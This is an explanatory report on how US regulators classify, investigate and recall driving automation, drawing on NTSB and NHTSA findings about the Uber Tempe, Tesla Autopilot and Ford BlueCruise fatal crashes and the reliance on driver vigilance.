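# What automated driving recalls reveal about moving consumer software culture into lethal autonomy

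## How driving automation is classified, regulated and recalled

Driving automation uses sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. The public encounters it in two main forms. Carmakers sell driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while the person in the driver's seat watches the road. Robotaxi companies, of which Alphabet's Waymo is the largest in the United States, carry paying passengers in cars that do all the driving within a set area. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, oversees both. It can investigate suspected defects and order recalls, and it opened its first investigation of Autopilot in 2016.

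The software in a car with driving automation keeps changing after the sale, as a phone's does, and its errors can kill people who never chose to use it. Parts of the industry also adopted consumer software culture from the phone and web business, which means releasing early, learning from users in the field, updating often, and leaving much of the responsibility for safe use with the user. Recall records let us check whether these habits preceded the failures and whether they were connected to them.

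"Lethal autonomy" can refer to automated cars that kill by accident or to autonomous weapons that apply force on purpose. Carmakers want their cars to hit nobody, so every death results from a malfunction, misuse or bad luck. A weapon can fail by striking the wrong target or by not striking the right one. NHTSA's files cover only accidental deaths, so they are direct evidence about machines whose errors can kill but apply to weapons only by analogy.

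### Who has to notice the stopped car

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Most of the industry uses this scale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), and NHTSA uses it in its proposed rules and guidance. An easy way to understand the levels is to ask whether the driver or the system must detect a car stopped in the lane ahead.

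In a Level 2 vehicle, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over at any moment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator, examined two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains that Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control, which maintains speed and following distance, so that above 65 mph it would not slow for a vehicle the sensors had never registered as moving. At long range, the system can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, but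 Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation to react with enough confidence in conditions like these, which left the driver responsible for avoiding a collision.

Level 1 automation assists with either steering or speed. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take back control on request. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in certain circumstances, including detecting and responding to a stopped car. It needs no human ready to take over and treats anyone inside as a passenger. A Level 5 system would do the same everywhere. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems (ADS), and the boundary that matters most for safety and blame is between Level 2 and Level 3.

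An automation level describes how driving is divided between the human and the car. It doesn't measure how well the car drives, and a Level 2 car may handle hours of city traffic without help. The level also depends partly on the developer's intent. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a prototype counts as an automated driving system (ADS) if its developer intends the mature version to be one, even with a safety operator on board. Two cars could therefore drive the same street equally well, each with a person supervising, and be classified differently.

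### Limits, monitoring and updates

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A manufacturer can enforce these limits in software or only describe them in the manual. With BlueCruise, Ford enforces some and only describes others. The hands-free mode works only on mapped, limited-access highways that Ford calls Blue Zones, and only up to 80 mph. The hands-required mode runs up to 113 mph and has no restriction on road type, but it needs visible lane markings. Roadworks alone do not switch off the hands-free mode, but a closed or narrowed lane usually does.

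Level 2 automation depends on the driver watching the road, so most Level 2 cars have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to detect whether the driver is paying attention and to issue warnings if not. In the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks gaze and head position, and the car first warns drivers after they have looked away from the road for more than five continuous seconds. In hands-required mode, the car also measures the turning force the driver's hands apply to the wheel and warns after 15 seconds without any. Ford designed the camera system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness.

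An over-the-air update is a software change that the manufacturer sends to vehicles remotely. It can add a feature, alter how the car brakes, or repair a dangerous fault. The owner may notice little difference between the three, but the law distinguishes between them.

### From certification to recall

No federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum levels of performance (NHTSA, 2020). NHTSA then buys some vehicles from dealers and tests them for compliance. No federal standard yet covers how an ADS must behave in traffic. NHTSA has confirmed that companies may already put ADS vehicles on public roads if they meet existing standards.

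The agency has begun to fill this gap. In July 2026, its top official, Jonathan Morrison, said it would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, and would aim to finish before President Trump's term ends (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The Office of Management and Budget's rulemaking entry describes a request for public comment on how to assess ADS safety, so the work is still at an early stage. Until such rules exist, the main federal check is defect law, which applies after vehicles are released.

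The process usually starts with complaints, crash reports or news stories. No fixed number of them triggers an investigation. If a pattern emerges, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the manufacturer for information and gauges the size of the problem. If the office is still concerned, it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper technical study. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis.

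The office can miss those targets badly. In October 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system despite its name, performs in glare, fog and other poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records the upgrade to an engineering analysis in March 2026. The preliminary stage, which covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, took 17 months, long enough for software to go through many versions.

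NHTSA can order a recall if the evidence points to a safety defect, but the process is slow. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the agency must make an initial decision, publish it and hear the manufacturer's arguments before reaching a final decision. Few cases reach that stage. A company must file a defect report, without being ordered to, once it learns of a defect and decides "in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. The vast majority of recalls begin with little or no involvement from the agency, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*. The duty to report therefore depends partly on the company's own judgment of its product. NHTSA can challenge that judgment and impose civil penalties on a company that fails to report, but only if it discovers the failure.

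A recall is the legal process that follows, in which the manufacturer notifies NHTSA and the owners, describes the defect and the risk, and remedies the defect free of charge. The manufacturer may choose to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. Under the U.S. Code, failure to repair a vehicle adequately within 60 days of its "presentation" is evidence of unreasonable delay. The word "presentation" implies that the owner drives the vehicle to a dealer.

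If a recall remedy does not seem to work, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the recall covered the right vehicles and fixed them. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because its cars could pass stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had finished installing on November 17, more than three weeks before the filing. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query after finding that most of the incidents reported during its investigation had happened after the update. The law also lets NHTSA hold a hearing on whether a manufacturer has met its duty to provide a remedy, and order it to take specified action if it has not.

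### Unreasonable risk, and why an update can be a recall

The law compels a recall only if there is a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. NHTSA (2016) explained in an enforcement bulletin how courts had interpreted these terms and how the agency would apply them to automation. The bulletin is guidance, not binding law.

A vehicle or component is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. "Significant" means only more than trivial, and depends on the failure rate, the importance of the part and the harm that failure causes. The agency can establish a defect from a bad performance record alone, without explaining the engineering cause. A software hazard with a known cause is also a defect, even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road.

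To find that a defect poses an unreasonable risk, NHTSA must generally expect it to cause a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths in the future. The threshold is close to zero for grave hazards. In a 1977 case about carburetors that could start engine fires, a federal appeals court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries would be unreasonably large. Some defects, such as those that cause loss of vehicle control, may pose an unreasonable risk by their nature, however few crashes they are likely to cause.

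The most important part of this law for driver assistance is that normal operation includes abuse by owners that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. One court said the protection was "not limited to careful drivers". In 2016 NHTSA applied this principle to semi-autonomous systems, saying that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but fails to allow for the foreseeable moment when an inattentive driver must take over again. A warning in the manual to keep watching the road therefore does not settle whether the risk is unreasonable. Foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the instructions that a designer could have expected and designed against, is part of the design problem.

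Under the same bulletin, a fix delivered over the air can be a recall, though owners often complain that it isn't one. NHTSA treats software and its updates as motor vehicle equipment, and if software creates an unreasonable safety risk, that risk is a defect that requires a recall. A recall consists of the notice and the free remedy, whether or not the car goes to a workshop. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot and delivered the remedy over the air. Most updates are not recalls because they do not remedy a safety defect. But a manufacturer may have to issue a recall if its update introduces an unreasonable risk, or if it fails to supply secure updates that a system needs to stay safe.

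### What the NTSB and California can do

The NTSB investigates individual crashes, states their probable cause, and makes recommendations to whoever it thinks should act, including NHTSA, but it cannot compel anyone to follow them. NHTSA's defect investigations are narrower, covering only whether a class of vehicles has a safety defect, and the agency is badly placed to investigate its own omissions. In the BlueCruise report, the NTSB criticised Ford's driver monitoring and speed control. It also criticised NHTSA for missing a statutory deadline on technology to prevent drunk driving, and found that the lack of federal guidance on partial automation had led to safety-critical gaps in design.

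Companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy an ADS on the state's public roads, whereas NHTSA has no power to require permission in advance. The DMV can suspend a permit without first proving a defect in a whole class of vehicles. It did this to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The permits do not cover Level 2 systems, but the DMV also licenses manufacturers and dealers to sell cars in the state, which lets it act against misleading advertising. How long states will keep their present role is uncertain, because NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes replacing "an onerous patchwork" of state laws as a principle of federal policy.

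### What companies must report

For years NHTSA learned of many crashes involving driving automation from the news. In June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which requires named companies (106 as of May 2026) to report certain crashes. The order's third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order in its current form while planning to turn it into a regulation.

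A crash falls under the order if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. The next step depends on the type of system and the harm.

| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
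| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage only, expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the following month |
| Property damage only, $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report only if no other vehicle was involved or the ADS vehicle did the striking |

The reporting period begins when the company has notice of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a newspaper, even if it has not verified the facts. Penalties for late, incomplete or false reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies may ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the vehicle was inside its design domain. Anyone using the public data needs these items to tell whether a system failed within its limits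 or outside them.

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparison between companies. The reports don't include mileage, so they provide crash counts but not crash rates, and they omit near misses. A company with poor crash detection may also report fewer crashes than one with good detection because it knows about fewer of them.

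### Six practices that can be checked

Consumer software culture is hard to observe, but we can test for it by breaking it down into practices that leave traces in a carmaker's release dates, manuals, warning timers and regulatory filings. Each of the six practices below has a counterpart in safety engineering, the discipline that grew up around aircraft, railways and chemical plants.

| Practice | Counterpart in safety engineering | Where it would show |
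|---|---|---|
| Release before hazards are analysed | Engineers identify what can go wrong, rate it, and settle on safeguards before release | Whether the analysis of a hazard predates public use or follows a crash |
| Use outside the design domain left open | The system refuses to engage outside its limits | Whether the feature switches on where the manual advises against it |
| Reliance on user vigilance | Designers expect attention to lapse and add a second safeguard | How long a driver can look away, and what the car then does |
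| Frequent updates with limited regression testing | Every change brings a fresh check of behaviour that worked before | Faults that an update introduced, and failures that persist after a remedy |
| Names and claims ahead of capability | Claims stay within the evidence for a stated use | Product names and advertising set beside the manual and the declared SAE level |
| Discretionary disclosure | Rules fixed in advance decide what to record and report | Missing data, late reports and redactions |

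A regression is a fault that an update introduces in behaviour that worked before, and regression testing means running the old tests again on the new version. The alternative to inflated claims is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case can be used to assess a claim such as "safe on mapped highways below 80 mph with an attentive driver", but "self-driving" is too vague to assess unless someone specifies where the system will operate and who will be watching it.

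The third practice rests on a long-standing finding that people who supervise a system that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which is known as automation complacency. This may get worse as the system improves but remains imperfect, since the driver has fewer reminders to watch. A manufacturer that names the driver as the safeguard is therefore relying on attention that its own product tends to reduce.

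The BlueCruise crashes show why it helps to keep the six separate. Ford weighed two hazards when it decided how the system would treat stationary vehicles above 65 mph, so the charge of releasing before analysis does not apply to that decision. The charge of relying on driver vigilance fits much better, because Ford knew that the car would often not brake and left the driver to do it. Whether Ford disclosed enough is arguable. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. Ford could reply that a driver who obeys the instruction to watch the road does not need the figure, but that reply is weaker where manufacturers are legally expected to plan for drivers who do not obey.

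A design domain can also be too broad. Ford had not excluded work zones from BlueCruise's domain, so the system could run hands-free through one with a reduced speed limit. The NTSB listed this among the system's deficiencies. Checking only for use outside the domain would miss this problem, because a driver using BlueCruise in a work zone was still within it.

A car that can receive a fix in days is safer, other things equal, than one that waits months for a dealer appointment, so frequent updating is not a fault in itself. Safety engineers also learn from products in use. The two traditions differ in how much they settle before exposing the public to the risk, and in how thoroughly they test the fix. The six practices are not unique to technology companies. Ford has built cars since 1903, so finding one of the practices in its record would show that it was in place before a crash, but not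 that it came from Silicon Valley.

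## What investigations of single crashes found

The NTSB investigates only a few road crashes, but it tries to establish what each car and driver did in the last seconds, often to a tenth of a second. Much of the evidence comes from the vehicles. In the BlueCruise crashes, the Fords' airbag controllers stored five seconds of speed, braking and steering data, and the driver monitoring units recorded where the drivers were looking. Investigators check this data against physical traces. In San Antonio, neither the Ford driver nor a witness remembered any lights on the stopped Honda. The NTSB examined the Honda's bulbs and found a stretched filament. Filaments stretch when a lit bulb is jolted, so at least one rear light was on.

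Investigators then ask whether the crash would still have happened with one thing changed, such as a slower car or a driver who was watching. An answer based on speeds and distances is fairly firm, more so than one that rests on a manufacturer's simulation. The manufacturer also takes part. Ford was a party to both BlueCruise investigations, and the NTSB needed its help to retrieve and decrypt much of the data.

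Investigating a crash can show how it happened, but not how often such crashes happen. The board chooses cases because something went wrong, and it does not collect data on uneventful trips. Uber's test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times when one of them killed a pedestrian there in 2018. We are looking at this route only because someone died on it, so its trips are not a fair sample. Even if they were, one death would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in two million trips to one in 9,000.

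### Tempe: a pedestrian the system detected but did not brake for

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber was testing the car, which was not a consumer product, on public streets with an Uber operator in the driver's seat. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

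| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
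| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph and was more than 100 metres away, which left ample room to stop. The software failed to predict where she would go. It calculated an object's future path partly from its past positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified her, it therefore lost the record of her steady walk across the road. It also used the classification to assign a goal, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along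 that lane. It could predict that an object would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that object as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, because Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking in an emergency. The company defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that began more abruptly than a set limit. The software then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, or until the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the delay began. Uber said it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

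After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. Stopping from 43 mph at that limit takes about 27 metres, but the car was roughly 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began, and it hit her at 39 mph.

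The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo both regarded the two systems as incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This was Volvo's estimate of its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The NTSB's narrower finding that Uber removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it is harder to dispute. The incompatibility was not permanent, since Uber made Volvo's systems available while its own was driving after the crash.

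The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet used to log events, but its records show that she had not touched it in the last 19 minutes before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before impact and did not look up until about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

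The operator had completed a three-week training course, driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award a few months earlier. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely reviewed such footage of its operators. It had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise used two, as Fortune (2019) reported. A second person could have shared the monitoring and would have made it harder for her to watch television unnoticed.

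The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing failings at Uber: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture", meaning that Uber lacked the people and procedures that make safety part of ordinary decisions. Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune. The board also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian, who had crossed outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment.

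After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as the system allowed even when it could not prevent a collision. It put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. We have only the company's word for that figure. The fixes were mostly to rules and staffing that Uber could have examined before it put the cars on the road, and it was already predictable that people would cross away from crosswalks.

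### Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach: Autopilot in customers' hands

Two years before the Tempe crash, a customer died while using a driver assistance system. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was heading east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes towards a local road. The car hit the side of the semitrailer, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*.

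Tesla had not designed Autopilot to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and Autopilot could not do so. The Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* reproduces this finding and a statement by the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, that safeguards should have prevented the driver from using the system on certain roads. Highways with side roads have crossing traffic, so the hazard came from both Autopilot's inability to identify the truck and its use on that type of road. Autopilot measured the driver's engagement by the turning force on the steering wheel, and it detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on.

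The NTSB's probable cause included both the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention. The board also found that Autopilot's design had allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods and to use the system in ways Tesla's guidance advised against. Goldin reported in *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* that the board warned drivers would keep misusing such systems unless the systems operated only in the conditions they were designed for.

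The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019. A truck pulled out of a farm's private driveway to cross the southbound lanes of US Highway 441 and turn left, and a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot struck it. As in Williston, the road had crossing traffic, and the driver did not react to a hazard that an attentive person would have had time to see. The crash shows that a customer could still use Autopilot on such a road nearly three years after Williston, though two crashes cannot establish how dangerous Autopilot was on these roads compared with an ordinary car.

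The fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 fits this line of evidence less well. It happened on a freeway, so a rule confining Autopilot to freeways would have made no difference. The driver was playing a game on his phone while Autopilot steered, and a better check on his attention might have made a difference. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA evaluate Tesla's system and ensure that any defects were corrected.

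### What the NTSB asked for in 2017

After Williston, the NTSB sent two design recommendations to the six carmakers that then sold Level 2 vehicles. It asked them to build in safeguards that keep the automation from operating in conditions it was not designed for, and to develop a better way to sense whether the driver is engaged than measuring turning force on the wheel. That force shows that a hand is present but not where the driver is looking.

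In its 2026 report, the NTSB rates five makers' responses to the recommendation on sensing engagement as acceptable and the response of the sixth, which it does not name, as unacceptable. All six are still marked "open", almost nine years after the board first made the recommendation. An open, acceptable rating means that a maker's plans satisfy the board, but the maker may not have changed every car on the road.

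The NTSB says the Teslas in its earlier investigations used steering-wheel force to judge driver engagement and relied on drivers to use Autopilot only on suitable roads. The Delray Beach crash happened almost 18 months after the board made its recommendations. Because the board cannot compel manufacturers to follow them, one that disagreed could keep selling the same design unless NHTSA intervened.

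### BlueCruise: two crashes with nothing broken

Ford did not receive the recommendations because it did not sell Level 2 cars in 2017, but it built many of the recommended safeguards into BlueCruise. The hands-free mode works only on mapped highways, and a camera monitors the driver's eyes. Nevertheless, two Mach-Es in this mode crashed within nine days in early 2024, killing three people.

The San Antonio crash happened on Interstate 10 at 9:48 p.m. on February 24. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda CR-V that was stationary in the centre lane. The road was lit and straight enough for the Ford's driver to have seen the Honda from about 1,300 feet away, roughly 12 seconds before impact, and another car had just swerved around it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at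 the road for about one second in total, in three glances. Police saw no sign that he was intoxicated. The Honda's driver, who died, had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver impaired. That may explain why his car was there, but investigators could not establish the reason.

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, in a work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone, and both men died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08, and found that cannabis might have worsened her impairment. She was probably also using her phone. Another car had swerved out of the lane ahead of her and may have hidden the stopped vehicles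 until late, but investigators could not determine whether it had, because the Ford had stored only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead.

Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. In Philadelphia, the system that combines camera and radar data registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. It assigned that detection a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. San Antonio has no equivalent data because the module that should have stored it failed to record the crash.

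The board named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It attributed the San Antonio driver's failure to distraction and the Philadelphia driver's to impairment and distraction. In both cases it linked the distraction to overreliance on the automation. Because of weaknesses in its gaze monitoring, BlueCruise classified both inattentive drivers as attentive in the final seconds, although it had warned each of them within the previous half-minute.

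The NTSB also criticised several of Ford's design choices, only some of which contributed to a crash.

- **Speed.** BlueCruise can run with or without a feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. The Ford in Philadelphia was going so far over the limit that the feature must have been off. Even with it on, Ford let drivers set a margin of up to 20 mph, so the car could have gone through the work zone at 65. The board listed Ford's poor integration of speed control as a contributing factor. At 45 mph the driver would have had nearly eight seconds of clear view instead of five, and the car's collision systems would have been more likely to help.
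- **Emergency braking.** Drivers can switch it off while BlueCruise is steering. Neither driver had done so, which means that this gap played no part in the deaths. It still removes a layer of protection just when drivers are likely to be paying less attention.
- **The work zone.** BlueCruise did not become more cautious there. It neither lowered the permitted speed margin nor warned an inattentive driver sooner.

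Investigators found no pre-existing mechanical defect in either Ford, and neither car had an unrepaired recall. This supports Ford in one sense, since nothing had broken, but it also means that the cars killed three people while working more or less as designed. The NTSB called the failure of the emergency braking "not unexpected", because both crashes went beyond what the leading test programmes covered. When Ford built the cars, the two main American programmes tested automatic braking for a stopped vehicle at 25 mph, and the European one tested it at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three. Ford, however, allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so over a wide range of speeds good test results were little guide to whether the car would stop.

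A federal standard will partly close that gap. From September 2029, most new cars must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph and must at least begin braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The board calculated how this might have changed the San Antonio crash. A car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the same distance as one that could just stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. According to one study the board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. The calculation is optimistic because the standard does not require a car to brake that early above 62 mph.

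### Why a traditional carmaker shows the same pattern

If these failures came only from the habits of technology companies, Ford should have avoided them. Ford may have picked up some of the same habits. It sells hands-free driving as a subscription, and drivers must agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, which lets Ford learn from customers on the road. But Ford had not adopted the whole consumer software model. Both cars were running BlueCruise 1.0, which they had left the factory with and which was still the latest version available for them in 2024, so frequent updates cannot have caused these crashes. Ford had also put a hard limit on where the hands-free mode would work.

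A better explanation is that Ford and Uber both feared their cars would brake for hazards that weren't there, so both held back braking in some of the most dangerous situations and relied on a person to intervene. The fear was reasonable, but the person's attention was least reliable after the automation had coped for a long time. A company can end up with this arrangement whether it started out making cars or apps. Similarly, in Tesla's crashes, the car was known to be unable to perceive some hazards, and the driver had stopped watching for them.

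Weak regulation is another part of the explanation. The NTSB (2026) said that drivers could disengage Ford's emergency braking during hands-free driving because there were no federal performance standards for these systems. Without a shared minimum standard, each maker decides how to balance convenience against safety, and customers may well prefer the car that interferes less.

The NTSB's selection of cases may make the companies look more alike than they are. It has found overreliance on automation in every Level 2 crash it has investigated, but attentive drivers usually brake and so avoid the kind of crash it would investigate. These cases therefore cannot show that BlueCruise is as dangerous as Autopilot was, or that Ford's safeguards achieved nothing. The Williston and Delray Beach crashes both involved trucks crossing the road. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on highways with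 dedicated entrance and exit ramps, where crossing traffic is rare, so Ford's restriction probably prevents some crashes of that type. The restriction could not help with a car stopped in a highway lane, and it does not apply to the hands-required mode.

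## NHTSA's defect investigations of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

The NTSB investigates individual crashes, but a recall requires a defect that a class of vehicles shares. To look for one, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation collects as many crash reports as it can, removes crashes with another explanation, and sorts the rest by how they happened. If cars of different models and ages keep crashing in the same way, the cause is probably something they have in common. The office learns less about each crash than the NTSB does, but it can detect patterns across many crashes.

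NHTSA opened a defect investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas had crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. It upgraded the investigation in June 2022 to study whether Autopilot weakened drivers' supervision. The investigation eventually covered about two million cars, and NHTSA closed it on April 25, 2024, according to the agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

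### Sorting 956 crashes

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two rounds of review covering 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was on at the time or shortly before. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied the cars' camera video, data logs and event data recorders. The other 510 crashes came from Standing General Order reports over the following year. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some.

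| Group | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
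| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its case against Autopilot on the first three groups, which totaled 467 crashes. It set aside the other 489, including 16 of the 29 fatal crashes. That excluded more than half of the crashes, but an allegation that automation was on is weak evidence by itself. In June 2026, a runaway Tesla killed a grandmother in her home in Texas, and early accounts linked the crash to self-driving. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators then found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

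But NHTSA excluded some crashes for reasons that did not clear Autopilot. It had too little data to classify 131 of them, which could have belonged in any group. Another 75 involved Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that NHTSA has investigated in separate cases.

Frontal collisions made up 32% of crashes in the first round and 13% in the second. The drop is hard to interpret because the second round used a different source of crashes and more limited data, though Autopilot may also have improved. NHTSA said the two rounds led to similar conclusions.

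### Five seconds to react

The 211 frontal collisions killed 14 people. To find out whether an attentive driver could have reacted, investigators measured how long the hazard was visible before impact. They had enough data to do this for 109 of the 143 frontal collisions in the first round. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. It was visible for two to five seconds in 42 crashes and for less than two seconds in eight.

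Five seconds is usually enough time for a driver to stop before hitting a stationary hazard. At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), a hazard that comes into view five seconds before impact is about 156 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 47 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, takes another 70 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). The car stops after 117 metres, almost 40 metres short of the hazard.

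A driver who reacts more slowly, in 2.5 seconds, still stops in 148 metres. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the driver with the quicker reaction would need 169 metres and would hit the obstacle, but at about 23 mph instead of 70. On a dry road at 70 mph, a driver can take up to around 3.7 seconds to react and still stop in time, so some of the drivers in the two-to-five-second group could probably have stopped too.

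In the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y struck the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway, much as in Williston seven years earlier. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. In March 2023, in North Carolina, another Model Y travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus.

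None of this establishes that Autopilot made frontal collisions more likely. Like the NTSB's cases, the review contains only crashes, and it has no comparison group of people driving by hand, who also hit things in plain view. It also lacks visibility times for 34 collisions. If the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all of them, the share with five seconds or more falls from 54% to 41%. The figures are much better evidence about the safeguard Tesla relied on, which was drivers catching what Autopilot missed. Many of these drivers had time to do so and did not.

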